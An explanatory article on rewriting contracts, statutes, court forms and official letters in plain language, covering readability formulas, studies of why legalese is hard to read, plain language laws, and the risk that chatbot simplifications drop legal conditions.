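# Automated simplification of legal and administrative texts for lay readers

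## What does it mean to simplify a legal text, and for whom is it done?

Simplifying a legal text means rewording a contract, insurance policy, statute, court paper or official letter so that people without legal training can follow it. Editors and lawyers have done this by hand for half a century. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now do it in seconds at almost no cost.

*Writing Effective Letters*, a guide for US federal employees, simplifies a sentence from a Veterans Administration letter about mortgage relief during active military duty. The original reads, "You will incur no penalty or obligation to repay the forgiven interest amount." The plain version makes the same promise in easier words: "You will not have to pay a penalty or the forgiven interest amount." A note explains that the forgiven interest is any interest above a 6 percent rate.

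The editors made a mistake elsewhere in the same letter. In the original, the agency told borrowers who had already fallen behind that the lender could put off the overdue amount until their active duty ended, and that they should arrange a repayment schedule "at that time". The rewritten letter moves the advice to arrange a schedule into the paragraph on how to qualify for relief, and leaves out both the timing and the arrears. A soldier who has never missed a payment could conclude that the relief depends on negotiating a schedule now. The mistake probably didn't cause anyone to lose a house, but the guide, which predates language models, presents the two versions as an example of good practice.

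The letter explained a statute. If a borrower and a lender went to court, the judge would apply that statute and the mortgage contract, so these are the binding texts. A simplified version aims to be easier to read while keeping the legal meaning, which is what the binding text requires, permits, grants or excludes, with its conditions and exceptions. Lay readers are people without legal training who have to understand such a text or act on it.

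### Four operations under one name

When a bank rewrites its loan agreement in everyday words and has customers sign the new version, it changes the binding text itself. The older version no longer applies. If the drafters dropped an exception, the contract no longer contains it, and both the bank and the customer are bound by the new wording.

Adding a simplified version beside the binding text does not change the law, but the two documents may conflict. For *Plain Language Prospects in American Public Law*, Jones interviewed twelve people in and around the US Congress during the 2009 health care debate. A Senate staffer told Jones that the Finance Committee had a plain English version of its bill before the drafting office turned it into statutory language, and that two senators had argued over which version to debate. A journalist had no doubt about which version would become law, saying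 "it's not the clear language bill".

Summarising differs from both because the writer leaves things out on purpose, though in practice the difference is hard to see. *Medicare Fraud Letter*, another official before-and-after pair, concerns suspected fraud against the US public health insurance for older people. The original described what might happen to a doctor or clinic: re-education, special audits, recovery of overpayments, prosecution, expulsion from the programme, fines or prison. In the plain version, the agency will find out whether the problem was an error or fraud and let the reader know the result. That is probably enough for a patient who reported an odd bill, but it would be a serious omission for the clinic.

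Moreno, Sanchez-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *HULAT-UC3M @ CLEARS2025 Subtask 1*, found the same drift in a collection of 2,400 notices from Spanish town halls, each paired with a plain version by human experts. The notices averaged 431 words and the plain versions 189. Some plain versions lacked relevant content, and others contained information that was not in the original. Much of the collection was local news and event listings, so little legal meaning was at stake, but a version that drops more than half the words is at least partly a summary, even if it is called a simplification.

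Answering a question about a text also differs from simplifying it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether the landlord may keep the deposit gets the lease applied to their situation as they described it, perhaps incompletely. The answer also depends on what they ask. A tenant who does not know that the lease contains a notice deadline will not ask about it and may never learn of it.

### Who does the simplifying

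In issuer-side simplification, the insurer, agency or court that issued a text also simplifies it. In reader-side simplification, the reader gets a simpler version elsewhere, from a friend, an advice centre or, increasingly, a chatbot.

Who can check a simplified text depends on whether the issuer or the reader has it simplified. An issuer has the binding text and employs people who know what each clause is for. They can compare the two versions before the issuer releases either, and if they miss a mistake, the issuer can correct it once for everyone. When a reader uses a chatbot, often the only person who sees the output is the one who could not understand the original. The chatbot writes a new version for each user, so other users cannot catch an error in it, and the issuer may never learn that the version exists.

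Who simplifies a text also affects who answers for mistakes. An agency puts its name on its own leaflet, so a reader harmed by an error in it knows whom to complain to. If the reader uses a chatbot to simplify the text instead, the issuer can fairly reply that it never wrote the sentence the reader followed. Responsibility then falls on the company that supplies the chatbot, or on nobody.

Language models made it common for readers to simplify legal and administrative texts themselves. A language model is an AI system that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to instructions. It writes a small fragment at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of the instruction, the pasted document and what it has written so far. Its developers don't program the rules of contract law into it, but they do train it further, on examples and ratings, to follow requests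 such as "explain this letter in simple words".

A language model can produce smooth prose whether or not it preserves an exception in the original. The basic process doesn't check the result against the original's legal meaning unless a developer or user adds that step. The model also omits details when instructed to. Moreno and colleagues told RigoChat-7B-v2, a small Spanish-language model, to keep only key people and institutions and to condense lists of secondary participants into phrases such as "other authorities". That instruction is sensible for a text about a town festival, but applied to a lease it might remove a guarantor.

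### Plain language and easy language

Vecchiato's *Clear, easy, plain, and simple as keywords for text simplification* (2022) distinguishes three ways of defining plain language. The first uses readability formulas, which calculate a score from surface features such as sentence length and word length. The second uses lists of recommended and discouraged wording. The third, which the international associations of plain language specialists settled on, is based on whether readers got what they needed.

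Their definition is now part of an international standard, ISO 24495-1, *Plain language* (2023), from the International Organization for Standardization. The standard defines plain language as communication whose "wording, structure and design are so clear" that its intended readers can easily find the information they need, understand it and use it. The introduction distinguishes this from mechanical measures such as readability formulas. A good score therefore does not make a text plain, and an author who wants to be sure has to test the text on readers.

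Readers have to find the information they need before they can understand it. *Writing Effective Letters* reports that readers of benefit decisions from the Department of Veterans Affairs had learned to skip to the second page and compare their old disability rating with the new one. If the number was the same, the agency had turned them down. Such a letter would still fail if every sentence were short, because the decision would be just as hard to find.

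ISO also tells authors to leave out what readers do not need, but not to hide or leave out what they need to know. These instructions rarely conflict in a recipe but often do in an insurance policy, because almost no customer needs to know about an exclusion for burst pipes until it decides a claim.

The second part, ISO's *Plain language* (2025), deals with legal communication. It adds a definition of the legal term of art, a word or phrase with a distinct technical meaning that can differ from its ordinary one. It calls for words that are both familiar and legally accurate, and for authors to consider what happens if a reader misses something important. It defines a legal document as any that "establishes or explains" rights or obligations, so a treaty and a consumer leaflet both qualify. That breadth is convenient for a writing guide, but it also groups binding texts with explanations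 of them, even though a mistake has quite different effects in each.

The contract-drafting specialist Ken Adams criticizes the standard on a related point in Adams Drafting's *ISO 24495-2*. ISO recommends "layering", or presenting information for different readers in separate columns or sections of one document. Adams replies that a contract should not say the same thing twice, because two wordings can lead to a dispute over which one prevails, and that ISO should at least have acknowledged the risk. Adams is surely right about the risk in contracts, but the objection has less force for a leaflet or covering letter, where readers can see that the binding text is somewhere else.

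Easy language is stricter than plain language. Inclusion Europe, a European association for people with intellectual disabilities, describes its version, easy-to-read, as information in simple words and sentences that these readers can understand, with difficult words explained. Moreno and colleagues list typical rules: one idea per sentence, very common words, bulleted lists, and plenty of visual examples. Spanish guidance on easy reading also requires people with intellectual disabilities to validate the text, which software cannot do for them.

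Researchers use the labels "plain language" and "easy language" inconsistently. Vecchiato cites some who use "plain language" for texts aimed at people with disabilities and "easy language" for texts aimed at other weak readers, the reverse of the usual sense, so a study's title doesn't reliably show which kind of text it tested. Vecchiato notes that simplified forms for people with disabilities can carry a stigma. The bigger legal issue is that easy language may drop technical terms that a plain version would keep and explain, and it leaves less room for conditions. An easy-language lease is therefore likely to work better alongside the binding text than as a replacement for it.

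### The readers

The best measure of how well adults read is the Survey of Adult Skills, which tests people aged 16 to 65 on practical reading tasks. It is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, which gives the latest results, reports that on average 26 percent of adults scored at or below Level 1, on a scale that goes up to Level 5. The share ranged from 10 percent in Japan to 53 percent in Chile. People at Level 1 can find clearly signposted information in a short text, typically one page of up to a few hundred words with few distractions.

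Legal texts are full of conditions, and the OECD reports that conditional information is frequent in literacy tasks at Level 4. Only about 12 percent of adults reach Level 4 or 5. Some adults below Level 4 can still follow conditions, since readers at Level 2 can weigh more than one criterion. Level 4 tasks involve long, dense texts in which the relevant information is scattered among distracting details, and an insurance policy fits that description.

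Official letters also contain sums and forms. OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that 31 percent of adults are weak in reading, numeracy or both. These adults typically struggle to fill out basic forms. The figure excludes people over 65, who receive many letters about pensions and care. Among those tested, the oldest group, aged 55 to 65, had the lowest scores.

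Many lay readers are reading in a second language. Foreign-born adults with foreign-born parents scored 44 points lower in literacy than native-born adults with native-born parents, almost a full proficiency level (50 points in the middle of the scale). Much of this gap reflects differences in background, such as education. OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?* reports that among adults with low skills, the median native speaker took 5.4 seconds to judge whether a test sentence made sense, and the median non-native speaker took 7.5.

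Some people could not take the test because of the language barrier and instead answered a short questionnaire on the doorstep, available in 43 languages. Of these, 31 percent had a post-secondary qualification or higher. A newly arrived engineer, for example, may need a translation far more than shorter sentences. ISO counts translation among the things an author may have to provide.

People with intellectual disabilities are harder to count. The OECD breaks down its literacy results by age, gender, education, immigrant background and parents' education, but not by disability. Legal texts are also hard for fluent graduates who read a technical legal term in its everyday sense without noticing the mistake, and these lay readers would not show up as weak readers in any literacy survey.

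ISO's rule is that a document with several audiences should put the primary one first, so a tax form should suit the taxpayer before the tax office. This rule is awkward for binding texts. The tenant may be the primary reader of a lease, but the judge's reading settles any dispute.

### Plain language laws

The modern plain language movement began with consumer paperwork. In 1973 Citibank, worried about how many customers it was suing over bad debts, voluntarily adopted plain language, and its plain promissory note, a borrower's written promise to repay, became famous. In 1977 New York became the first US state with a plain language law for consumer contracts, as Jones recounts, and several other states followed. Those laws apply to the binding text itself, whereas the federal Plain Writing Act of 2010 applies mainly to explanations. According to the Center for Plain Language's *U.S. Federal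 Plain Language Guidelines*, the Act covers documents that help people get a federal benefit or service or file taxes, that give information about a benefit or service, or that explain how to meet a federal requirement. It does not cover statutes. Jones points out that it also rules out judicial review and creates no right that the public can enforce. The Act remains in force, but in 2025 the US General Services Administration redirected plainlanguage.gov, which had carried the federal writing guidelines for over two decades, and the guidelines disappeared from the site. The Center, a private body, reposted them.

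Other countries have gone further with the law itself. Sweden has promoted plain legislation since 1976 and has linguists examine every bill before printing, according to Jones (2013). Ireland's Attorney General can restate statutes in a more readable format. Canada requires plain language in federal communications with the public, and Israeli accessibility regulations of 2013 mandate simplified language in services. All these duties fall on governments, businesses and other issuers, and none covers a chatbot's simplification of a contract that a reader pastes into it.

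## Why are legal documents hard for lay readers?

Scholars have offered two explanations. One is that law is a system of technical concepts, and people who have not studied them will misunderstand a contract however well a lawyer words it. In that case, a simplified version could do little for lay readers, who would still need a lawyer. The other is that lawyers write badly, in sentences that would be hard to follow on any subject. Better writing could then remove much of the difficulty without any change to the law.

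An experiment can help separate difficulty caused by wording from difficulty caused by missing legal knowledge. Researchers reword a contract clause without changing its legal meaning, then test readers on both versions. The legal concepts are the same in each, so if missing legal knowledge is the whole problem, readers should do equally badly on both.

### Contracts and their readers

Before running their experiments, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, compared contracts with nine other kinds of English, such as newspapers, blogs and film scripts. The collection contained about 10 million words, about 3.5 million of them from contracts. Four features were far more common in the contracts: clauses inserted in the middle of sentences, rare words with familiar equivalents, passive verbs, and unusual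 capitalization.

Common features aren't necessarily hard to read, so the researchers then tested 184 lay readers in two experiments, using excerpts with and without these features. Readers, including experienced ones, remembered and understood less of the excerpts that had the features. According to MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese*, lay readers typically recalled about 38 percent of a legal document and between 45 and 50 percent of its plain English version.

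Removing inserted clauses from legal documents improved recall the most, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *Objection No One Can Understand What You're Saying*. Replacing rare words with common ones, such as "lessee" with "tenant", also helped. Passive verbs and capital letters did not make the documents harder, although style guides have long warned against the passive.

The researchers conclude that the difficulty comes largely from the strain on working memory, the small amount a person can keep in mind at once. They think missing legal knowledge matters less. The experiments show that wording matters a good deal, but it is less clear how much difficulty remains once the wording is good. Readers of the plain versions still forgot at least half of what they read, but people can forget things they understood. Recall is also a severe test here, since a tenant can reread a clause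 in a lease.

Bad wording seems to affect strong readers as well as weak ones. In a related experiment, *What did I sign?*, people with more reading experience understood more of a contract, though they did not recall more. But legal wording lowered the scores of experienced and inexperienced readers by similar amounts.

### Centre-embedding

The inserted clauses that did the most damage are a case of what linguists call centre-embedding. A writer places one clause inside another, so that the reader must hold the first part in memory until it resumes. Here is a short example, made up for the purpose:

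> A tenant whose deposit, which the landlord must return within 30 days, is returned late may claim interest.

The subject is "a tenant" and its verb is "may claim". Thirteen words stand between them. Within those thirteen, another eight separate "deposit" from "is returned". A reader who has got as far as "30 days" is therefore still waiting for two verbs. The embedding is easy to undo:

> The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days. If the landlord returns it late, the tenant may claim interest.

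The new version is 20 words long, up from 18, but each subject now stands next to its verb.

Legal sentences are hard to read because of their structure as well as their length. *Under What Conditions Can Recursion Be Learned?* contrasts centre-embedding, which places material in the middle of a sentence, with phrases added at the end, as in "the dog on the sidewalk near the tree by the house". Each phrase added at the end makes a sentence slightly harder to understand, but material in the middle makes it harder still because it separates words that depend on each other.

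In real contracts, the inserted material is often a definition. Martínez and colleagues cite a clause that cuts an employee's severance pay if certain company payments would be taxed. A 22-word bracket defining "Total Payments" separates the payments from the verb. The improved version puts the definition afterwards, in separate sentences.

Ken Adams, who also objects to part of the ISO standard, calls the improved clause "still a mess" in *A Comparative Corpus Analysis Tells Us Nothing We Don't Already Know* (Adams on Contract Drafting). He also defends definitions inside sentences as useful for drafting. The first complaint is fair, since the new clause still contains "hereinafter" and "hereof". But the researchers changed one feature to show its effect, and Adams has no evidence that readers cope well with definitions in the middle of sentences.

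### Lawyers as readers and writers

In a second study, published in 2023, the same researchers gave 105 US lawyers the tasks they had given lay readers. The lawyers recalled about 45 percent of the legal wording and more than 50 percent of the plain wording, in both cases more than lay readers did. But lay readers given the plain text recalled at least as much as lawyers given the original, which suggests that plain wording improved recall on this test about as much as legal training did.

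The researchers then asked another group of more than 100 lawyers to rate the two kinds of contract. These lawyers judged the plain versions to be of higher quality and as enforceable as the originals, and thought clients would be more likely to sign them. They were also more willing to hire the person who wrote the plain versions. No court ruled on the contracts, so the enforceability rating reflects only the lawyers' opinion. In the Scientific American article *Even Lawyers Don't Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*, the law professor Jeremy Telman said that lawyers often keep awkward wording because a court may already have tested it, and that changing it means "rolling the dice". Martínez replied that if the wording were bulletproof, nobody would have challenged it in court.

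Before the study, the researchers listed five possible reasons why lawyers write as they do. Lawyers might be so used to the style that they no longer notice how hard it is. They might want to impress other lawyers, protect their fees, or convey ideas too complex for simpler words. Or they might just copy old contracts. Lawyers' own trouble recalling the text makes the first reason less likely, and the ratings are evidence against the next three, which leaves copying. Edward Gibson, the senior researcher, guessed that lawyers start with an old contract and insert each new restriction into an existing sentence.

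In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024) tested whether embedding comes from adding details to a draft later, using people who had no old contracts to copy. They asked 200 native English speakers in the United States to write laws against crimes such as arson, bribery and drunk driving, and stories about people who committed them. Participants received all the details at once for half of the tasks, and for the other half they wrote a draft from a shorter description and then revised it to add the rest. If the explanation were right, the revised texts should contain more embedding, but the researchers found no significant difference.

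In the laws, 48.1 percent of sentences had a centre-embedded clause, compared with 5.8 percent in the stories. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a law about arson has to cover every possible arsonist and a story does not. In a better-matched second experiment, 80 people either wrote a law or played a tour guide explaining the same law to foreign visitors. Embedded clauses appeared in 54.6 percent of sentences in the laws and 25.7 percent in the explanations.

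Together, the two experiments give both explanations some support. The share of embedded sentences was about 20 percentage points higher in informal explanations of a law than in stories, most likely because rules come with conditions. It was another 29 points higher when participants had to write the law itself. These are rough comparisons between different groups of participants, but they suggest that more than half of the extra embedding does not come from the content.

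Under the researchers' "magic spell hypothesis", people write laws in unusual language, as they do spells, because both are supposed to change the world by being pronounced. In a pilot experiment, people who wrote magic spells rhymed in 58.8 percent of their sentences, while people who described a magical event rhymed in 1.8 percent. In MIT News' *MIT study explains why laws are written in an incomprehensible style*, Gibson says he suspects that the first laws happened to use embedding and later writers imitated them, but that nobody knows yet.

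This is a plausible account of why the style persists, but it is less convincing as a refutation of the copying explanation. Revising one's own draft once, minutes later, is a poor imitation of how lawyers add exceptions to a template over decades. The researchers also counted embedded clauses without checking whether the tour guides' explanations kept every condition, so the experiments leave open whether plainer wording can be equally precise.

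Statutes have kept their difficult style through half a century of campaigns against it. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity* (Martínez, 2024) compared every law that the US Congress passed between 1951 and 2022 with four other kinds of text from the same years, about 225 million words in total. The laws had longer sentences and more embedded clauses, passives, rare words and capitals than the other texts. Most of these features had not become meaningfully less common since the plain language movement began. *So much for plain language*, an earlier version of the study that stops at 2009, found that some had become more common.

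Official efforts to simplify statutes have largely failed. Martínez draws this conclusion about legal texts in general, but US plain language laws mostly apply to texts other than statutes, such as consumer contracts and official explanations. Researchers have usually used readability formulas to try to determine whether these laws have improved those texts.

### Readability formulas

The formula that appears most often in this debate is the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level. It estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs to understand an English text:

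grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

According to *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025), word length stands in for difficult vocabulary and sentence length for difficult grammar. Both are rough measures, and their weights come from reading tests on native English speakers, so they may not suit the many lay readers for whom English is a second language.

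Two short sentences are enough to show how the formula can go wrong.

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your electricity company will telephone you tomorrow. | 7 | 17 | 15.8 |
| Time is of the essence. | 5 | 6 | 0.5 |

For the second sentence, the score is 0.39 × 5 + 11.8 × (6 ÷ 5) − 15.59 = 0.52. By this measure, a child who has just started school could read it, while the message about the telephone call requires almost a university degree. But "time is of the essence" is a legal term of art. Many lay readers will take it as a request to hurry, but in a contract it generally makes a deadline strict, so that if one side misses it, even by a day, the other may end the contract.

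The score also ignores word order. The embedded sentence about the tenant's deposit would get the same grade with its 18 words in reverse order. The score falls when a writer replaces a comma with a full stop, even if the second half then makes no sense. *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts* (2026) shows mathematically that, in a common statistical model of text, the score of a long document settles at a value that depends only on its mix of topics. According to the paper, the formula still has some value because a text's vocabulary can reflect real difficulty.

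These flaws matter for automated simplification because researchers often use the same formula to judge its output. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025), a survey of such tests, warns that the results can be misleading. A program can score well by splitting sentences and choosing short words, even if readers don't understand the result or the legal meaning is lost.

### Two million contracts

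Contracts can score very poorly on these measures. In *Readable Contracts Part 3*, the legal writing specialist Wayne Schiess applied the formula to part of the collections from the 2022 study. The contracts averaged 42 words a sentence and a grade of 19, compared with 17 words and a grade of 9 for everyday English. A grade of 19 corresponds to the end of law school. The longer sentences would account for 9.75 of the ten grades' difference (25 extra words × 0.39). Schiess points out that these were commercial contracts, which lawyers wrote for other lawyers.

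Consumer contracts are also hard to read. The law professors Shmuel Becher and Uri Benoliel scored the readability of the sign-up terms of the 500 most popular US websites that use them, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Commonly used consumer contracts too complex* (2019). The average score was close to that of articles in academic journals. In The Conversation's *Research shows most online consumer contracts are incomprehensible*, Becher and Benoliel write that a reader would need more than 14 years of education to understand the terms.

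A much larger study, Arbel's *The Readability of Contracts* (2024), found nearly the opposite. Arbel collected about 2 million contracts from several decades and many industries, and the consumer agreements had almost the same median reading scores as daily news articles. Arbel also found that different readability tools can give the same text scores up to 4.6 grades apart, and found no good source for the popular claim that Americans cannot read above an eighth-grade level.

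If readability tools are as poor as Arbel maintains, a score that matches a newspaper's does not prove that a contract is readable. Arbel's case is strongest against people who rely on these tools, because they cannot use readability scores to prove a crisis when the same scores rate consumer agreements as readable as the news. The disagreement between tools may also explain part of the gap between Arbel's results and Becher and Benoliel's, since 4.6 grades is roughly the difference between an academic article and an ordinary magazine. The samples differ too, because website terms are only one kind of consumer agreement.

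Arbel's results do not contradict the recall experiments either, because Martínez and colleagues measured what people remembered and understood, and the formulas cannot detect the feature that hurt recall most. But Arbel gives a reason not to apply the findings about contracts in general to every consumer contract. The law professor David Hoffman, who commented on drafts of Arbel's paper, summarises the trends in *Consumer Contracts are Fairly Readable, Suprisingly Sloppy, and Sometimes Irrelevant*. Consumer contracts and privacy policies have become more readable and concise or stayed about the same, while commercial contracts have grown wordier and more complex.

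Hoffman notes that one remaining obstacle is the amount of text in consumer contracts. Telman regards the length and number of these contracts as the main problem with everyday agreements, and admits to never reading online terms before accepting them. Most customers would not read a 40-page agreement even if every sentence were as clear as a newspaper's.

### What better sentences cannot cure

Court forms are useful for studying the difficulties that remain when sentences are short. *The Journey to Comprehensibility* (Grieshofer, Gee and Morton, 2021) examines the 35 most downloaded court forms in England and Wales and 50 forms for cases about children. Many people complete such forms without a lawyer. Cuts to legal aid took effect after 2012, and the share of private family hearings in which at least one side had no lawyer rose from 55 percent that year to 80 percent in 2020.

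Complete sentences in the forms averaged about 15 words, compared with 45 in one sample of statutes. The true average for the forms is somewhat higher, because the software could not join the parts of sentences that branch into a list of options. Even so, a readability formula would probably rate many of the forms as easy. The hard sentences were concentrated in the guidance, where readers most need help.

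The longest sentence, at 82 words, explains how to work out a tax exemption for a dead person's estate. It is the only guidance for the question it accompanies, and it depends on the word "legitim", the share of an estate that Scottish law reserves for the children. Splitting it into several shorter sentences, as the paper suggests, would make the order of the steps clearer. Readers would still need to be told what legitim is and how to find out whether anyone can claim it.

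Cross-references are harder to remove. On one form for adoption cases, applicants must name the court order they want. The guidance does not set out the choices, but identifies two kinds of order by the section of the Adoption and Children Act 2002 that governs each, with a short description in brackets. It then tells applicants for one order to attach a draft of another form, and applicants for the other to supply details listed in a separate set of court rules. Simplifying only the guidance could make every sentence clear and still leave readers to consult two documents written for lawyers.

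Defined terms cause a similar problem inside a single document. A home insurance policy may cover "Flood", with a capital letter, and define it thirty pages later as water that rises from outside the building. Someone with a burst pipe could understand every word of the promise of cover and still wrongly think it applies to them. Martínez and colleagues made the definition of "Total Payments" in the severance clause easier to read, but it still refers to payments under another section, and a reader who does not look them up cannot tell what the term includes.

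Some of the rules that decide a dispute are not in the document. A statute may cancel a plainly worded clause in a lease, and a tenant who believes the clause will give up money unnecessarily. Courts also supply terms that a contract lacks. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a negotiated term from real contracts, described a situation in which it would matter, and asked people to predict what it had provided. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice as often as chance, and experienced lawyers were right 59 percent of the time. Several language models were right 88 percent of the time on the same contracts, so a contract can contain clues to a missing term that most people do not notice. The models were right only about 60 percent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual, and in those cases a lay reader's ordinary assumption about the term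 would also be wrong.

Many lay readers struggle most with knowing which facts matter. The same adoption form asks applicants to explain briefly why they want the order, and the note instructs them to "include material facts on which you rely, identifying any rule or statutory provision". The instruction is short, but the note does not list the rules, and without them a parent cannot tell a material fact from an immaterial one. The parent may write a page about the other parent's character and leave out the date on which the child moved in. *The Journey to Comprehensibility* describes the legal scholar Rabeea Assy's argument that this skill takes legal training and that nobody can acquire it by reading a plain version of a text. That seems too strong for simple claims, where a checklist of relevant facts could tell readers much of what they need to include. However, Grieshofer and colleagues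 cite experiments in which people kept their mistaken ideas about the law even after someone had corrected them.

*Bringing legal knowledge to the public by constructing a legal question bank* (2025) treats the difficulty as one of navigation, since people must identify the right legal issue and find the relevant rule before they can solve a problem. Examples would help, but courts and officials often avoid them for fear of appearing to give legal advice, which can make their guidance less useful.

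Grieshofer and colleagues analysed the wording of the forms but did not test anyone who had to complete them, so they cannot tell how often each obstacle leads to a mistake. The court service reported that 92 percent of users were satisfied with the online child arrangements form, but that figure measures their experience of the website, not whether they understood the questions or presented their case properly.

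A lay person who misunderstands court rules cannot count on a judge to make allowances. In *Barton v Wright Hassall* (2018), the UK Supreme Court decided by three to two that people who represent themselves should normally learn the rules for any step they take in a case. The majority made an exception for rules that are "particularly inaccessible or obscure".

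## Can a legal text be made plain without changing what it requires?

Courts expect lay readers to follow rules that many of them cannot understand, so rewriting them in plainer words is an obvious remedy. Many lawyers object that plain words cannot have the same legal effect. Over the past forty years, skilled drafters have rewritten contracts, court rules and much of Britain's tax law, with far more time and review than a chatbot's answer gets. Their successes and mistakes are a good guide to the difficulties of simplifying legal text, whether a person or a program does it.

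### The case for plain drafting

In 1994 Jack Stark, a critic of plain drafting, argued that statutes should put accuracy before clarity, and called slowing readers down "a trivial consideration". Joseph Kimble, probably the most persistent advocate of plain legal language, replied in *Answering the Critics of Plain Language* that the two goals rarely conflict. In one of his examples, the Law Reform Commission of the Australian state of Victoria cut the state's Takeovers Code by almost half, and experts in the subject checked and rechecked the new version for accuracy. Another of his examples is weaker. An Australian task force cut one section of the country's company law from 15,000 words to 2,000, but partly by abolishing requirements, which changes the law.

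Kimble (2024) argues in *Flimsy claims for legalese and false criticisms of plain language* that terms of art make up a tiny part of most legal documents, that plainer words can replace many of them, and that lawyers overestimate how settled the meanings of the rest are. As evidence, Kimble points to the many cases that dispute the meaning of supposedly precise terms. This proves less than it seems to, because lawsuits mostly concern the doubtful uses of a word, so a term that is clear in most uses can still be disputed in many cases.

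Kimble also argues that rewriting exposes mistakes that the old style hides. Kimble's 1999 essay *The Great Myth That Plain Language Is Not Precise* gives the example of a contract clause in which two parties each promise to cover the other's losses if someone sues. If someone sues company A and company B has to pay, the clause lets B take over A's defence and sets out who must agree to a settlement. The lawyer David Daly had published a plain version, and another lawyer wrote in with two objections: it did not make clear that B must pay A's legal fees until B takes over the defence, and it left out a rule that B does not have to pay for a settlement made without B's consent. The objector concluded that the original, though nearly unreadable, at least got "the intended legal relations right".

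Kimble accepted that the objections were fair, but found ten faults in the original clause. It referred to "such Section" after naming three sections. For no obvious reason, it seemed to let B join the defence only if A had sent a notice, and it set no deadline for joining. Experienced lawyers had read the clause without noticing these problems, which supports Kimble's point that dense wording can look more precise than it is.

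Kimble then wrote a third version to settle all the objections, but it again changed what the clause required. The original gave B ten days to act from the day A gave notice. Kimble's version starts the ten days when B receives the notice, because Kimble thought the original should have said so. Kimble also dropped, without mentioning it, the condition that B could not unreasonably refuse consent to a settlement. In Kimble's version, B can refuse a sensible settlement and owe nothing towards it.

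Plain words did not cause either change, and half a sentence would restore the condition. The Law Reform Commission of Victoria made the same argument about its own work, saying that someone can easily add a missing detail without returning to the old style. But someone has to notice the omission first, and here, in an essay defending the accuracy of plain drafting, a leading expert lost a condition from a single clause.

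### How many words have courts defined?

Kimble's claim that terms of art are rare relies on a small study, Barr, Hathaway and colleagues' *Legalese and the Myth of Case Precedent* (1985). Lawyers often defend old wording by saying that courts have already interpreted it. To test this, the researchers took a standard Michigan agreement for the sale of land, about 1,820 words long, and circled the words and phrases that courts seemed likely to have ruled on. They then searched Michigan Supreme Court decisions from 1937 to April 1985.

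| Result | Words or phrases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A court discussed them as a significant issue | 15 | marketable title, liquidated damages |
| They appear in decisions that may be precedent | 24 | earnest money, null and void |
| Not searched, but may have precedent | 11 | escrow, title |
| Total | 50 | |

The fifty words and phrases equal about 3 percent of the text's 1,820 words. Their true share is higher, though probably still small, because the researchers counted each one only once, however long it was and however often it appeared, while the total includes every word and every repetition. They searched the decisions of only one court, and they called the project a first step that could hardly be conclusive.

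The more serious problem is that the 50 terms are not spread evenly through the agreement. One 33-word sentence sets out what happens if the buyer defaults, and it contains five of them: "option", "declare", "forfeiture", "retain" and "liquidated damages". A careful drafter could shorten it:

> If the buyer defaults, the seller may either enforce this agreement or declare a forfeiture and retain the deposit as liquidated damages.

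This version has 22 words and omits "hereunder" and "hereof", neither of which is among the 50 terms. But "liquidated damages", a sum that the parties fix in advance as compensation, has to stay or be explained carefully. If a rewriter changed it to "as a penalty", the seller might lose the right to the deposit, because courts often refuse to enforce penalties. The 3 percent figure is therefore some evidence that drafters can remove most legalese safely, but it is little help in judging the risk of changing the words that remain.

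Later writers made the finding sound stronger. Another column in the *Michigan Bar Journal* reported that the committee had checked about 1,800 "likely words", although the researchers had searched only the likely words among those 1,800. The University of Texas' *Readable Contracts, part 2* reported that only 3 percent of the words had ever been defined by a court, although the researchers had looked at only one court. The post still takes a sensible middle position, accepting that terms of art are few but warning that replacing them can add risk or take more words. It also asks who would pay to rewrite commercial contracts that lawyers will read anyway.

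The researchers' allies tried to apply the result. In 1988 they helped the Michigan Association of Realtors write a plain English sales contract, according to a later *Michigan Bar Journal* column, but most member companies never used it.

### One word in Rule 56

Kimble later applied these ideas as the consultant who led the redrafting of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in the United States federal courts. Rule 56 covers summary judgment, in which a judge decides a claim without a trial because there is no genuine dispute about any fact that matters. From 1938, the rule provided that summary judgment "shall be rendered" when the party asking for it showed that there was no such dispute.

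Gensler (2010), in *Must, Should, Shall*, gives an account from inside the advisory committee that wrote the new version. The federal judiciary had set up a group in 1991 to improve the style of all its rules, and had hired the legal writing expert Bryan Garner. Garner thought that drafters had used "shall" in so many senses, sometimes within a single rule, that they should stop using it. The word does cause trouble. Kimble counted more than 1,200 cases about it in one US reference work.

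The committee began restyling the civil rules in 2002, on the principle that it would change only the style. If a new wording seriously risked changing the meaning, the committee either rejected it or moved it to a separate track for changes of substance. The old rules contained almost 500 uses of "shall". The committee changed 375 of them to "must" and dealt with the rest by tightening sentences, using the present tense, or choosing words such as "may", "will" and "should".

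The word "may" can be ambiguous in legal texts. *Plain Language in the Written Law* (Leen van Besien, 2023) describes a model confidentiality clause in which either party "may disclose" information to the other. The clause could permit disclosure or mean only that disclosure might happen.

In Rule 56, the committee rejected "must" as too rigid, because Supreme Court opinions suggested that a judge could sometimes send a case to trial even when the requirements for summary judgment were met. It rejected "may" as too weak, because the Supreme Court had also described summary judgment as an integral part of the system. It settled on "should", which its drafting guidelines allowed for this kind of instruction. In an official note, the committee explained that courts "will seldom exercise the discretion to deny summary judgment" when the requirements are met. It assumed that judges have this discretion,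 but many lawyers believed that they had none. In its standard note for the restyled rules, which Justia's *Rule 56* reprints for the neighbouring Rule 55, the committee described the changes as "intended to be stylistic only".

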